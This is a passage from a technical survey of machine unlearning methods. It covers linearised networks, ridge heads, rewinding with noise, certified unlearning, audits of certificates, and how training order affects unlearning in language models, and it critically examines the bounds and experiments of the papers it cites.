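Here $\tau$ is the number of solver steps per request, $r$ the fraction of the data in each request, $\sigma$ the size of the noise, $d$ the number of weights, $b$ the batch size and $\beta$ the largest curvature of any example's loss. The $c$'s are constants, and $\alpha$ is any positive number small enough to keep the denominator positive. More steps shrink the first term. It includes $d$ because each request adds noise to every weight, and the next removal step has to remove that noise. The second term comes from the solver's random batches and remains however long the solver runs.

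The bound is very loose at the settings they used. For the object photographs of Caltech-256, $\mu$ was about 0.0005. Even if $\beta$ were only 1, and it is probably much larger, $\gamma^\tau$ would take about four million steps to fall by two thirds. Three passes over the dataset's roughly 30,000 photographs take at most about 1,400 steps in batches of 64. After so few steps, the bound is many times the number of weights, so it guarantees nothing. The solver used momentum and probably converged much faster than the proof assumes, but only experiments can show that.

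### How well the model forgot

Golatkar and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet and tested six image datasets. They deleted a random 10% of the training images in ten separate requests. They then compared the result with a retrained linearised network by measuring errors on deleted, retained and new images, the difference in outputs, the time needed to relearn the deleted images, and the success of a membership attack. They could not tell the two models apart on these measures. Fisher forgetting did worse, especially on relearning time, which depends on everything in the weights. Each request needed two to three passes over the data, compared with 50 for retraining.

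Their method also did better than the alternatives when the forget set was a whole class, a kind of deletion on which Hsu and colleagues had seen the kernel jump collapse. Training the linear model directly has this advantage because a Newton step on a quadratic loss is equally accurate for large and small deletions.

The paper's good results for accuracy and forgetting come from differently trained models. The penalty in the forgetting tests was 50 to 100 times as strong as in the test that compared the model's accuracy with ordinary fine-tuning. The paper's plots show that a stronger penalty makes forgetting easier but, beyond some point, makes the model less accurate. I expect a single model trained for both to do somewhat worse on each.

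### The price in accuracy

Linearised networks used to be barely more accurate than a new final layer trained on a frozen network. *LQF* (Achille, Golatkar and colleagues, 2020) closed much of the gap to ordinary fine-tuning with three known techniques. One replaces the usual cross-entropy loss with squared loss, because the linear part of the output sums tens of millions of terms and can easily grow large enough to stall cross-entropy training. Another replaces the network's ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. A unit stuck at zero has zero gradient, and a linearised network keeps its initial gradients throughout training, so the weights feeding into that unit could never be trained.

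The third change was to rescale each step by an estimate of the inverse curvature. During training, an ordinary network moves to regions where the curvature is more even. In one example, the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature fell from about 1,480 to 180. A linearised network keeps the curvature it starts with, so without rescaling, SGD moves slowly in the flat directions.

The table gives test errors for a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet.

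| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | LQF | Plain linearisation | Final layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 14.1% | 14.5% | 15.4% | 15.7% |
| MIT-67 (indoor scenes) | 20.5% | 20.7% | 23.1% | 24.3% |
| Chest X-rays | 4.6% | 7.1% | 9.5% | 11.2% |
| Stanford Dogs | 13.8% | 12.4% | 10.5% | 9.9% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 19.6% | 24.0% | 28.4% | 29.2% |
| Aircraft | 14.5% | 34.5% | 48.4% | 54.2% |
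| Stanford Cars | 9.6% | 27.1% | 39.4% | 47.3% |

Linearising the network adds little error when the task resembles ImageNet, and for dogs the most restricted model is the best. For aircraft and cars, LQF makes more than twice as many errors as ordinary fine-tuning. Changing how the network pools its last features cut the error on cars to 16.3%, but the error on aircraft fell only to 29.2%, still twice that of ordinary fine-tuning.

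Achille and colleagues also trained a linearised network and an ordinary one on MIT-67 in stages, adding images and continuing from the previous weights each time. The linearised network stayed close to one retrained from scratch at every stage, while the ordinary network fell behind. They added data instead of deleting it, but the result shows the lack of path dependence that unlearning needs, where the old weights stop affecting the result.

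In *Tangent Transformers for Composition, Privacy and Removal*, Liu, Golatkar and Soatto (2023) extended the approach to a large vision transformer. Linearising its last attention block gave an average accuracy of 84.3% over seven datasets, compared with 85.0% for ordinary fine-tuning of the same block and 81.6% for training the final layer alone. Linearising still did much worse on the aircraft dataset, where the better of two linearised versions reached 62.2% and the better ordinary one 77.7%. A fully linearised transformer can also take twice as much computation to run.

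Their deletion method trains a separate model on each shard of the data, as SISA does, and needs no Newton step. Because the output is linear in the weights, averaging the models' weights gives the same output as averaging their predictions, so one network can replace SISA's collection of models. Removing one model's weights from the average removes everything its shard contributed, even if training stopped early. This also discards the shard's other examples, unless the owner retrains that model without the deleted ones. With 50 shards, dropping half of them lowered accuracy by only 4.0%. Splitting the data into 50 shards had a larger effect, reducing average accuracy from 84.3% to 75.7%.

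### Training only the final layer

The simplest linear model leaves the pre-trained network frozen and trains a new final layer on its features. Quan, Wu and Montana (2026), in *Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models*, do this with ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. If $f_i$ is the column of features for example $i$ and $y_i$ its label vector, the best final layer is

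$$W=(S+\gamma I)^{-1}G,\qquad S=\sum_i f_i f_i^{T},\qquad G=\sum_i f_i y_i^{T},$$

where $\gamma$ now stands for the strength of the penalty. Both $S$ and $G$ are sums over examples. To delete an example, the owner subtracts its terms and solves for $W$ again. There is no training path, no seed and no early stopping, and the method needs no noise.

This achieves exact unlearning, apart from rounding error. In double precision, the weights differed from those of a model trained centrally on the same data by about one part in a billion. In single precision, the difference was as large as 0.5%. With 768 features, $S$ has about 590,000 entries, which is easy to store. A linearised network has one feature for every linearised weight, so $S$ would be too large to store.

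With features from DINOv2, a large pre-trained vision model, the final layer reached 98.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 86.4% on CIFAR-100. That leaves little room for improvement on CIFAR-10. But Quan and colleagues compared this layer only with other final layers on the same frozen network, so their results don't show what full fine-tuning would have added.

The table above shows more clearly what is lost. If the frozen features don't record the details that distinguish two models of aircraft, no final layer can recover them. Linearisation helps because it adds many more features, but these are fixed too. Ordinary fine-tuning can develop new features for the task, and this ability also makes its loss non-convex.

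### Deleting without the retained data

All of these removal steps except subtraction need the retain set, which a company may no longer have. Ahmed, Basaran and colleagues try to do without it in *Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning* (2025). In a converged linear model, they can compute the gradient for the Newton update from the deleted examples, so they lack only the Hessian of the loss on the retain set. To estimate it, they perturb the weights by many random vectors $\delta$ and look for a matrix $X$ for which $\tfrac12\delta^{T}X\delta-g_f^{T}\delta$ matches the change in that loss, where $g_f$ is the gradient on the forget set. They can't measure this change without the retain set, so they use the change in loss on the forget set instead and assume the two are close.

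For squared loss, this substitution replaces the curvature of the retained examples with that of the deleted ones. The loss on the forget set changes by $g_f^{T}\delta+\tfrac12\delta^{T}H_f\delta$, where $H_f$ is the forget set's own Hessian. The terms in $g_f$ change sign with $\delta$ and average out, so with enough perturbations the best match is $X=H_f$. This is reasonable if the forget set is a large random sample and both losses are averages, but not if it consists of all the photographs of one person. The proof of the error bound also has a gap, because it squares an inequality whose terms can be negative.

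The CIFAR-10 experiments tested the deletion of random images from a linear classifier. With 5% of the images deleted, accuracy on new images matched retraining. With 10% deleted, it was 70%, against 72% for retraining, and with 15% deleted, it was 59%, against 73%. The match at 5% is weak evidence of successful unlearning, since retraining gave 72% or 73% in every case and an untouched model would probably have scored about the same. On CIFAR-100, with the last few layers of a network linearised and 20% of the images deleted, the method reached 60.0% accuracy, close to the 60.1% it reached with the true retained Hessian and the 62.2% from retraining.

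For a final layer on frozen features, a company can avoid the problem by storing $S$ when it trains the model. The company can then use $S$ to get the exact Hessian for the retained data after every deletion, without needing the retained images. $S$ reveals something about the data as a whole, so Quan and colleagues suggest protecting it with encryption-like aggregation or differential privacy.

### Data that the core has already learned from

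For the aircraft and bird tasks, Golatkar and colleagues put 30% of each task's training images into the core data. On aircraft, this made the linearised network more accurate and made forgetting easier, and accuracy rose further as they moved more images into the core. But nobody can then delete those images by changing the user weights, so a company that improves its fixed features this way gives up the ability to delete some of its data.

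Quan and colleagues likewise say that, in their method, correcting the final layer isn't enough if the frozen network learned from data that someone later withdraws. Retraining the core would remove the data, but it would also change $\nabla f_{w_c}(x)$ for every image, so the owner would have to retrain the user weights too.

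## Returning to an earlier checkpoint and adding noise

A company can train a whole network in the ordinary way, and still be able to delete examples from all of it, by saving a checkpoint during training. When a deletion request arrives, the company returns to the checkpoint, trains from there on the retain set, and adds noise to hide the forget set's remaining influence. This takes nearly as much computation as retraining if the checkpoint is early, while a late checkpoint avoids most of that computation but leaves more of the forget set's influence to hide.

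*Rewind-to-Delete* (2024) introduced this method for training on the full dataset at every step, and Mu and Klabjan extended it to SGD. They compare it with an older method for convex losses, from Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi's *Descent-to-Delete* (2020). Both methods train for $T$ steps on the full data and respond to a deletion with $K$ steps on the retain set, but they start those steps from different weights:

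$$\theta''_0=\theta_T\ \text{ (Descent-to-Delete)},\qquad \theta''_0=\theta_{T-K}\ \text{ (Rewind-to-Delete)}.$$

They then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight of the result, $\theta''_K$. With SGD, Descent-to-Delete is just fine-tuning on the retain set, which is the baseline in almost every unlearning paper.

Neither method requires special training, but the original model gets the same noise before anyone uses it, and so does the retrained model in the comparison. Customers therefore get a noisy model even if nobody asks for a deletion. The certificate also covers only the published weights. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) explains that Neel and colleagues distinguish this from a stricter standard that covers everything the owner stores. Rewind-to-Delete doesn't meet the stricter standard because the stored checkpoint has no noise and may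 have been trained on the forget set.

### Pairing the batches

The proof requires a bound on the distance between the unlearned weights $\theta''_K$ and the retrained weights $\theta'_T$. Since the target is a distribution, Mu and Klabjan can choose which random runs to compare, provided that each run, taken alone, has the correct distribution. Up to the checkpoint, they give the retraining run the same batches as the original run, except that a random retained example replaces each example from the forget set. After the checkpoint, they give the retraining and unlearning runs identical batches. This works when training draws examples with replacement, but most real training shuffles the data instead, which the proof doesn't yet cover.

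With this pairing, the gap between the runs follows the earlier drift recursion only until the checkpoint. After that nothing new adds to it, and each of the $K$ remaining steps multiplies it by at most $\gamma$. If the company deletes $m$ of $n$ examples and no gradient is longer than $G$, then for $\gamma\neq1$

$$\mathbb{E}\|\theta''_K-\theta'_T\|\le\gamma^K\cdot\frac{2\eta Gm}{n}\cdot\frac{1-\gamma^{T-K}}{1-\gamma}.$$

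To keep $G$ finite, training moves the weights back into a ball of fixed radius whenever they leave it. The table gives the bound for each kind of loss, where $\mu$ is the smallest curvature of a strongly convex loss and $L$ is the largest absolute curvature. The last column assumes 10,000 training steps and $\eta\mu=\eta L=0.001$.

| Loss | Factor $\gamma$ | Bound on the average gap | Steps to rewind to halve the bound |
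|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | $\sqrt{1-\eta\mu}$ | $\dfrac{2\eta Gm(\gamma^K-\gamma^T)}{n(1-\gamma)}$ | 1,372 |
| Convex | $1$ | $\dfrac{2\eta Gm(T-K)}{n}$ | 5,000 |
| Non-convex | $1+\eta L$ | $\dfrac{2Gm\left[(1+\eta L)^T-(1+\eta L)^K\right]}{nL}$ | 9,307 |

For a strongly convex loss, the number of steps to rewind hardly depends on the length of training. After a million steps, rewinding 1,386 of them would still halve the bound. For a non-convex loss, rewinding half of the run lowers the bound by less than 1%. Halving the bound requires a checkpoint from the first 693 steps because, under the bound, the earliest differences grow for the longest time.

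Kwok and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the first few hundred steps matter, though here because two runs can separate into different basins during that time. A checkpoint saved after the runs separate is already in the wrong basin, and further training on the retain set will probably leave it there.

Mu and Klabjan also prove a version without the ball, but its bound hardly depends on how many examples are deleted. The bound adds the random noise of both runs instead of cancelling the noise they share, so it stays well above zero even when $m=0$.

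The proof in Descent-to-Delete covers only strongly convex losses and relies on both runs ending near the same minimum. More steps bring the two closer, but SGD keeps jittering around the minimum, which adds a term to the bound that more steps cannot remove. The method may also save no time over retraining if the starting weights were already close to the minimum.

### Noise for a gap known only on average

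If the gap could never exceed some length $s$, the standard formula from differential privacy would require noise of

$$\sigma=\frac{s}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)},$$

which is about $4.8s$ at $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.00001$. With SGD, Mu and Klabjan can bound the gap only on average over seeds, so a few runs may be much further apart. They handle these with Markov's inequality. If the root-mean-square gap is at most $\Sigma$, the gap exceeds $\Sigma/\sqrt\delta$ with a probability of at most $\delta$. Using that length as $s$ gives

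$$\sigma=\frac{\Sigma}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}{\delta}},$$

and the rare exceptions raise the certificate's total failure probability to $2\delta$. At the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, the noise on each weight is now about 1,530 times $\Sigma$. To keep it at 0.01, the root-mean-square gap would have to be below 0.0000065.

That formula applies to Descent-to-Delete. For rewinding, Mu and Klabjan bound only the average gap, not the average squared gap, so Markov's inequality requires dividing by $\delta$ instead of $\sqrt\delta$. This raises the factor from 1,530 to about 484,000.

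Their smaller experiment shows what these factors mean in practice. They trained a network with 136,000 weights for 48 epochs on the records of 94,449 intensive-care patients, kept the weights in a ball of radius 10, and deleted about 1% of the data. With the constants they report, the non-convex bound on the average gap is about 19 after rewinding 14% of training and 18 after rewinding 35%. But no two points in that ball are more than 20 apart, so the theorem's bound is only slightly tighter than the one the ball already guarantees.

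For $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.00001$, the theorem would then require noise of about nine million on each weight. The standard formula, with the ball's diameter as $s$, would require only 97 and no rewinding. Either amount would destroy the network, since its weight vector has length at most 10.

### Hospital patients and faces

Mu and Klabjan first ran both methods without noise. On the patient records, the network predicted whether someone would stay more than a week. Rewinding moved the weights away from the original model and toward the retrained one. Continuing from the final weights moved them away from both models, and predictions improved even for the deleted patients.

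They also trained a ResNet-18 to classify the gender of people in 32,000 photographs and deleted about 2% of them. Here too, rewinding moved the network away from the original, but its distance from the retrained network hardly changed. Mu and Klabjan suggest this is because the theorem guarantees closeness only on average. The same result would be expected if the two runs had already separated before the checkpoint. Continuing from the final weights hardly moved this network.

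For the patient records, they then added noise. Each score in the table is the probability that the network ranks a randomly chosen long-stay patient above a randomly chosen short-stay one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Model | Retained patients | Deleted patients | New patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.741 | 0.753 | 0.740 |
| Retrained, no noise | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.732 |
| Rewound by 14%, with noise | 0.714 | 0.719 | 0.717 |
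| Rewound by 35%, with noise | 0.721 | 0.726 | 0.723 |

The network is still usable, but Mu and Klabjan set $\varepsilon$ to 10,000,000 and $\delta$ to 0.2. A certificate with that $\varepsilon$ would allow a test that flags one retrained model in a trillion to flag every unlearned one. Their formula doesn't establish even this guarantee, because it is valid only up to $\varepsilon=1$. It scales the noise as $1/\varepsilon$, but for large $\varepsilon$ the required noise falls only as $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. They also estimated $G$ and $L$ by sampling random weights, which may miss the worst case.

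Retraining lowered the score on deleted patients by only 0.001, so the drop to 0.719 mainly reflects damage from the noise rather than forgetting. At least in this experiment, the method did not provide both usable accuracy and a meaningful guarantee.

### Adding noise at every step

In *Langevin Unlearning* (2024), Chien, Wang and colleagues add noise to every step of both training and unlearning. Over time, the distribution of the weights depends less on the starting point and more on the current data, so continuing to train on the retain set gradually removes the forget set's influence. The method needs fewer unlearning steps when the original training was noisier.

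In principle this also works for non-convex losses, because noise can push a run over a ridge, but the crossing can take a very long time. In the earlier loss with two basins, the ridge is 0.25 higher than the basins, and the typical waiting time grows like $e^{0.25/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the noise strength. That factor is about 150 for $\tau=0.05$ and 70 billion for $\tau=0.01$. Chien and colleagues' non-convex bound similarly depends exponentially on several settings, and they call it "not tight enough to be applied in practice" in a passage quoted by Mu and Klabjan. Their SGD version, *Certified Machine Unlearning via Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024), covers only convex losses.

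Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, need neither convexity nor a limit on curvature, and the original training can be ordinary SGD. They start from the final weights, shorten them to length $C_0$ if they are longer, and repeat

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta\big(\Pi_{C_1}(g_t)+\lambda x_t\big)+\xi_{t+1},$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient on retained data, $\Pi_{C_1}$ shortens it to length $C_1$ if it is longer, $\lambda$ is the weight decay and $\xi_{t+1}$ is fresh noise. Any two runs start at most $2C_0$ apart. Their gradients can push them apart by at most $2\eta C_1$ per step, however sharply the loss curves, while weight decay pulls them together and noise hides part of what remains. Another version, model clipping, shortens the weights at every step instead of the gradients.

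After enough noisy steps, the owner can continue training on the retain set without noise. This repairs some of the damage without bringing back information about the forget set that can no longer be recovered from the weights. In Mu and Klabjan's comparison, the method kept the original network's accuracy on the patient records, although again at $\varepsilon=10{,}000{,}000$.

Mu and Klabjan object that the method meets only a weaker definition of unlearning. The method guarantees that models which have unlearned different sets of examples look like each other, but not that they look like a retrained model. Setting every weight to zero would meet this definition perfectly.

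The weaker definition is still useful for privacy, because the published model reveals little about what the owner deleted. But it doesn't ensure that the model resembles one the original training procedure would have produced. Mu and Klabjan's own definition does compare the result with the original procedure, but they include the final noise in that procedure, so a ruined model can meet their definition too.

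### A guarantee for every starting point

In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) tested the gradient-clipping method on a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell from 88% to below 20% once unlearning began, and 300 more steps without noise didn't restore it.

They argue that something like this is unavoidable. The guarantee holds for any two starting points, and the number of steps doesn't depend on where the method starts. The owner could therefore apply it to a network with random weights. If unlearning is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-indistinguishable for every pair of starts, then

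$$\Pr[\text{random start ends badly}]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\text{trained start ends badly}]+2\delta,$$

where "badly" means below some chosen accuracy. Suppose that unlearning a trained network fails to reach 85% accuracy only 1% of the time. With $\varepsilon=1$ and a tiny $\delta$, a random network put through the same steps would fail at most about 2.7% of the time. The unlearning method would then also train networks from scratch, so it couldn't be faster than the fastest way of retraining to about the same standard.

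This argument is strong when $\varepsilon$ is small, but at $\varepsilon=5$ the same calculation allows the random network to fail every time, so it rules nothing out. As Dolgova and Stich acknowledge, the argument also assumes that reaching a slightly lower standard takes about as long as reaching the original one. It doesn't apply to rewinding, because the proof for rewinding compares two runs that started from the same point.

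Their remedy is to protect only against starting points that are likely to occur. They replace the clipping diameter $2C_0$ with $\Delta(\rho)$, a threshold that the distance between the original and retrained models exceeds with probability at most $\rho$ when both use the same seed. To estimate it, they train ten pairs of networks and choose a value near the top of the measured distances. In each pair, one network trains on the full data and the other trains with different examples in place of the deleted ones.

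The certificate then depends on that estimate. Even if all ten distances fall below some value, the owner can be 95% confident only that at least 74% of all pairs do. Up to 26% could still exceed it, far more than a failure probability of 0.00001 allows. The twenty training runs also take more compute than retraining once, so the approach saves compute only if the owner reuses the estimate for many similar deletions. If a later measurement shows that $\Delta(\rho)$ was too small, the owner can recalculate $\varepsilon$ for the same model without unlearning again.

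The other part of the remedy spreads the noise over time. Dolgova and Stich divide the weight space into $k$ orthogonal blocks and apply noisy steps to one block at a time, holding the others fixed. Each step disturbs only $1/k$ of the coordinates, though the noise on each of those is no smaller. The network lost less accuracy this way and recovered more of it afterwards, with similar results for 2, 4 and 10 blocks.

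When a whole class was deleted from CIFAR-10, the method reached 83.4% accuracy on new images in 0.85 minutes, while retraining reached 86.1% in 46 minutes. Both misclassified every deleted image, but so did several methods without any guarantee.

### Testing a certificate by attacking it

A large certified $\varepsilon$ doesn't prove that much information leaks, because it is only an upper limit. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, looked for a lower limit. (Koloskova and Koyejo also helped to develop the clipping method, one of those they tested.)

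They set aside 4,500 CIFAR-100 images, divided them into batches, and in each run trained a network on a random half of those batches along with the retained data. They then applied unlearning to that half, and an auditor who knew the starting weights and the data order guessed from the network's outputs which batches had been used in training. If the guesses are right more often than a given $\varepsilon$ would allow, the true $\varepsilon$ must be larger. The test assumes $\delta=0$.

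Fine-tuning on the retain set had an $\varepsilon$ of at least 81.5, and a Hessian-based update had an $\varepsilon$ of at least 142.5. The Hessian-based method has a certificate, but its proof assumes a convex loss, according to Sarmasarkar and colleagues. For model clipping, the audit gave a lower bound on $\varepsilon$ of about zero, even with settings for which the proof guarantees only $\varepsilon=100{,}000$.

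The two kinds of method faced different tests, which makes the contrast between them less sharp. For methods without a valid proof, each batch was a single image. For certified methods, the auditor had six batches of 750 images, and there are only 20 ways to choose three of them. Even perfect guesses in ten runs would show only that $\varepsilon$ is at least about 4, and more runs would raise that figure slowly. The researchers also varied the batch size for gradient ascent on the forget set, a method with no guarantee. The lower limit on $\varepsilon$ was 90 with single images and at most 1.3 with nine batches of 500. A result near zero with six batches therefore can't rule out substantial leakage about single images.

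For model clipping, though, the proof is probably very loose. At $\varepsilon=100{,}000$, each step shortened the weight vector to a length of at most 0.225 and then added noise of 0.001 to every weight. The network has roughly a quarter of a million weights, so the noise vector was about 0.5 long, more than twice the length of the weight vector. Shortening the sum to 0.225 again left about 40% of what remained of the old weights. Ignoring the gradients, about 0.01% would be left after ten steps, and the method took 4,041 steps. The method had practically discarded the old network, and any accuracy had to come from training on the retain set afterwards.

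Rewind-to-Delete also passed the audit, but its original theorem requires full-batch training. After 40 epochs of such training, the network's accuracy on the hundred classes was only about 4%, so it had learned little that the audit could detect.

The audited $\varepsilon$ comes closer to the certified one when the weights have a simple distribution. For a linear regression that gets only clipping and noise, the auditor showed that $\varepsilon$ is at least 2.5, while the proof gives 10. For a Newton update on a one-dimensional convex loss, the auditor showed only that $\varepsilon$ is at least 2.3, while the proof gives 100. Sarmasarkar and colleagues attribute this larger gap to a looser bound on the distance from the retrained weights. In the worst case they could construct, the actual distance was only 22% of the bound.

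They also measured how reducing the leakage of the Hessian-based method affects its accuracy on CIFAR-100. With noise of 0.001 on each weight, the lower limit on $\varepsilon$ was 142.5 and accuracy on new images was 51%. Five times as much noise reduced the limit to 28.5 and accuracy to 42%. Ten times as much reduced the limit to 0.2 and accuracy to 19%.

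## Language models trained on the same data in a different order

Rewinding and noisy fine-tuning both need the retain set, which for a language model can contain trillions of words. Even one pass over that much text takes a great deal of computation, so most unlearning methods for these models work mainly or only with the forget set. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) call a method local if it needs only gradients computed on the forget set. They ask whether a local method can succeed without knowing the order in which the model learned its data.

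The order of the training data matters because developers train language models in stages. They first pre-train a model on general text, then fine-tune it to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests or solve mathematics problems. Two models trained on the same data in different orders can end up with different weights.

The standard in this work is retrain equivalence, which compares predictions instead of weights. An unlearned model $\theta_u$ meets it if its predictions on $m$ test inputs are close to those of the retrained model $\theta_r$:

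$$d(\theta_u,\theta_r)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\|f_{\theta_u}(x_i)-f_{\theta_r}(x_i)\|^2\le\varepsilon.$$

This target is easier to meet than the literal one, because different weights can give the same predictions. It also applies to one pair of models rather than a distribution over seeds.

### Two linear models with opposite histories

Yu and colleagues prove their theorem for linear regression with more weights than examples. Training has two stages, A and B, and each stage minimises

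$$\|X\theta-y\|^2+\mu\|\theta-\theta_{\text{prev}}\|^2,$$

where $\theta_{\text{prev}}$ is the result of the stage before. This loss is strongly convex, so there are no ridges or basins and nothing like the chaotic start of deep-network training. But the penalty pulls the weights toward their previous values, so the minimum of the second stage depends on the first. For randomly drawn data, training on A then B almost always gives different weights from training on B then A. The order makes no difference if every input in A is at right angles to every input in B.

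Both models then unlearn the same forget set by gradient ascent, which takes steps that increase the loss on that set. If $X$ now holds the forget set's $k$ inputs and $y$ its targets, each step is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\frac{2\eta}{k}X^{T}(X\theta_t-y).$$

Subtracting one model's step from the other's cancels $y$. The difference $\Delta_t$ between the two models therefore follows

$$\Delta_{t+1}=\Big(I+\frac{2\eta}{k}X^{T}X\Big)\Delta_t.$$

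The matrix $X^TX$ has positive eigenvalues in the directions that the forget inputs span and zero eigenvalues in the directions perpendicular to them. Each step multiplies the difference between the two models by $1+2\eta s/k$ along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $s$, so the difference grows exponentially in the forget inputs' directions and stays the same in the others. If both models were within $\varepsilon$ of the retrained one, the distance $d$ between them could be at most $4\varepsilon$, so at least one has failed once $d$ exceeds $4\varepsilon$.

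The earlier linear model with two weights shows how this happens. The retained example has gradient $(1,0)$ and target 1, and the deleted example has gradient $(1,1)$ and target 3. Each example is one stage, with $\mu=0.02$. Retraining has only one stage, so it ends at $(0.98,0)$ whatever the original order was. A model that learns the deleted example last ends at $(1.98,1.00)$, and one that learns it first ends at $(1.01,1.49)$.

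With $\eta=0.01$, gradient ascent multiplies each model's error on the deleted example by 1.04 per step. After 118 steps, the model that was trained on the example last is within 0.02 of the retrained weights. The other has reached $(-24.6,-24.1)$. Stopping earlier wouldn't help, because its distance from the retrained weights never falls below about 1.

When the deleted example came last, training on it moved the weights only along its own gradient, so moving back along that line leads to the retrained model. When it came first, it changed the weights from which training on the retained example started, which changed that update too. Moving along the deleted example's gradient can't undo the second change, so a method limited to such moves would fail even if it knew the order.

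The models' different training histories create the initial gap between them but have little effect on its exponential growth. Gradient ascent on a squared loss would also drive apart two models that differed only in their seeds, and it eventually drives any single model away from any fixed target. The argument also assumes that both models have the same target, which is true when the forget set is a whole stage. If the forget set were only part of stage A, retraining in the two orders would generally give two different models, so the unlearned models should differ too.

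### Four stages of fine-tuning

In practice, people stop gradient ascent long before it ruins the model, so Yu and colleagues tested whether the order also matters over short unlearning runs. They fine-tuned five base models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on four datasets in turn: 4,000 instructions with responses, 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors from TOFU, 8,000 mathematics problems from GSM8K, and 4,500 refusals of unsafe requests. The refusals were the forget set and came first, second, third or last, while the other three datasets kept their order, so all four versions of a model share one retrained target.

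Each version then went through one epoch of unlearning by three local methods. Besides gradient ascent, these were negative preference optimization (NPO) and a simplified version called SimNPO. For a response with probability $\pi$ under the current model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ under the model before unlearning, the NPO loss is

$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

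The gradient of the NPO loss is the gradient-ascent step multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, where $r=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This factor starts at 1 and falls toward zero as the response becomes less likely, so the updates shrink for responses that the model has already forgotten. SimNPO leaves out $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

The forget score measures the drop in the average log probability of the trained refusal and 20 rephrasings of it. The table gives the scores for gradient ascent.

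| Model | Refusals learned first | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 7.893 | 5.341 | 6.346 | 0.178 |
| Llama 8B | 14.851 | 7.203 | 8.217 | 2.920 |
| Llama 13B | 0.475 | 0.330 | 0.621 | 0.146 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 5.330 | 10.082 | 8.143 | 0.547 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.119 | 1.368 | 2.704 | −0.855 |

A fall of 7.893 means dividing a probability by about 2,700, and a fall of 0.178 means dividing it by 1.2. The two largest models have low scores partly because Yu and colleagues used half the learning rate when applying unlearning to them. NPO gave almost the same scores as gradient ascent for Llama 13B, probably because the model changed so little that NPO's extra factor stayed close to 1.

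The side effects also depended on the order. After gradient ascent, Llama 13B's accuracy on GSM8K rose by 12 to 36 points, depending on when the model had learned the refusals. For Qwen 14B, the change ranged from a loss of 23 points to a gain of 6.

Two models can have different forget scores even if they reach the same target, because the probability of a refusal has further to fall in the model where it starts higher. But in the models that learned the refusals last, the probabilities usually fell least, even though they presumably started highest. Yu and colleagues also found versions of Llama 1B and Llama 8B that began with nearly identical predictions and still diverged during unlearning.

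The experiment didn't compare any of these models with a retrained one, so it shows that the four versions can't all be right, but not how wrong each one is. Most of the results also come from a single run. The Qwen 1.5B experiment was repeated with four seeds, and the confidence intervals were narrow for the first few steps and then widened. The algebra predicts this widening, since gradient ascent enlarges differences between seeds as well as between orders.

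### The recency effect and superficial forgetting

Yu and colleagues call the slow forgetting of the last training stage a recency effect. The model that had learned the refusals last had the lowest forget score in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. Yu and colleagues mention one exception, but their table has two, both with SimNPO. Slower forgetting usually came with less damage to other abilities. But when Qwen 1.5B had learned the refusals last, gradient ascent hardly made it forget them and still lowered its GSM8K score by 55 points.

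They suggest that a model that learns the refusals last fits them especially well because the learning rate falls toward the end of training. The fit may also be better because no later stage has disturbed it, as in the two-weight model. That model's error on the deleted example is 0.02 if the example came last and 0.51 if it came first, so gradient ascent starts with a gradient 25 times smaller when the example came last. Smaller gradients are unlikely to fully explain the language models' results, though, because Yu and colleagues trained them with a form of Adam, which rescales each step and should cancel much of the difference.

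Despite this effect, older knowledge is not always easier to remove. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) studies models that handle both images and text. It compares real faces and landmarks, which the models learned in pre-training, with invented ones added by fine-tuning. The invented ones disappeared much faster during unlearning. Pre-training may have tied the real ones to a lot of other knowledge, whereas Yu and colleagues reordered only short rounds of fine-tuning.

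The order can also determine what a model forgets. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues taught a 3-billion-parameter Llama model three responses to each of 40 unsafe prompts: a refusal and two differently worded openings of a harmful answer. They trained it on the responses in all six possible orders, then used gradient ascent to remove one of the harmful wordings. In four orders the forgetting was superficial, meaning that only the targeted wording became less likely than the refusal. In the other two, where the model learned the targeted wording first, both harmful wordings became less likely than the refusal. This pattern would be worth testing on more than 40 prompts.

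A developer who checks only the targeted wording would miss this difference. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) reports experiments that kept the facts fixed but varied how the training text expressed them. Both the variety of paraphrases and the structure of the data significantly affected later unlearning.

### When one step of gradient ascent is enough

Gradient ascent does have a proof of success in one non-linear setting. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025), in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, study a classifier with one hidden layer of ReLU units, in which only the weights into the hidden layer are trained. Earlier work had shown that if such a network fits its data and trains for long enough, the direction of its weights approaches a stationary point of another problem, which is to find the smallest weights that classify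 every example with a margin of at least 1. At such a point the weights are a weighted sum of the examples' gradients:

$$\theta=\sum_i\lambda_i y_i\nabla f(x_i;\theta),\qquad \lambda_i\ge0,$$

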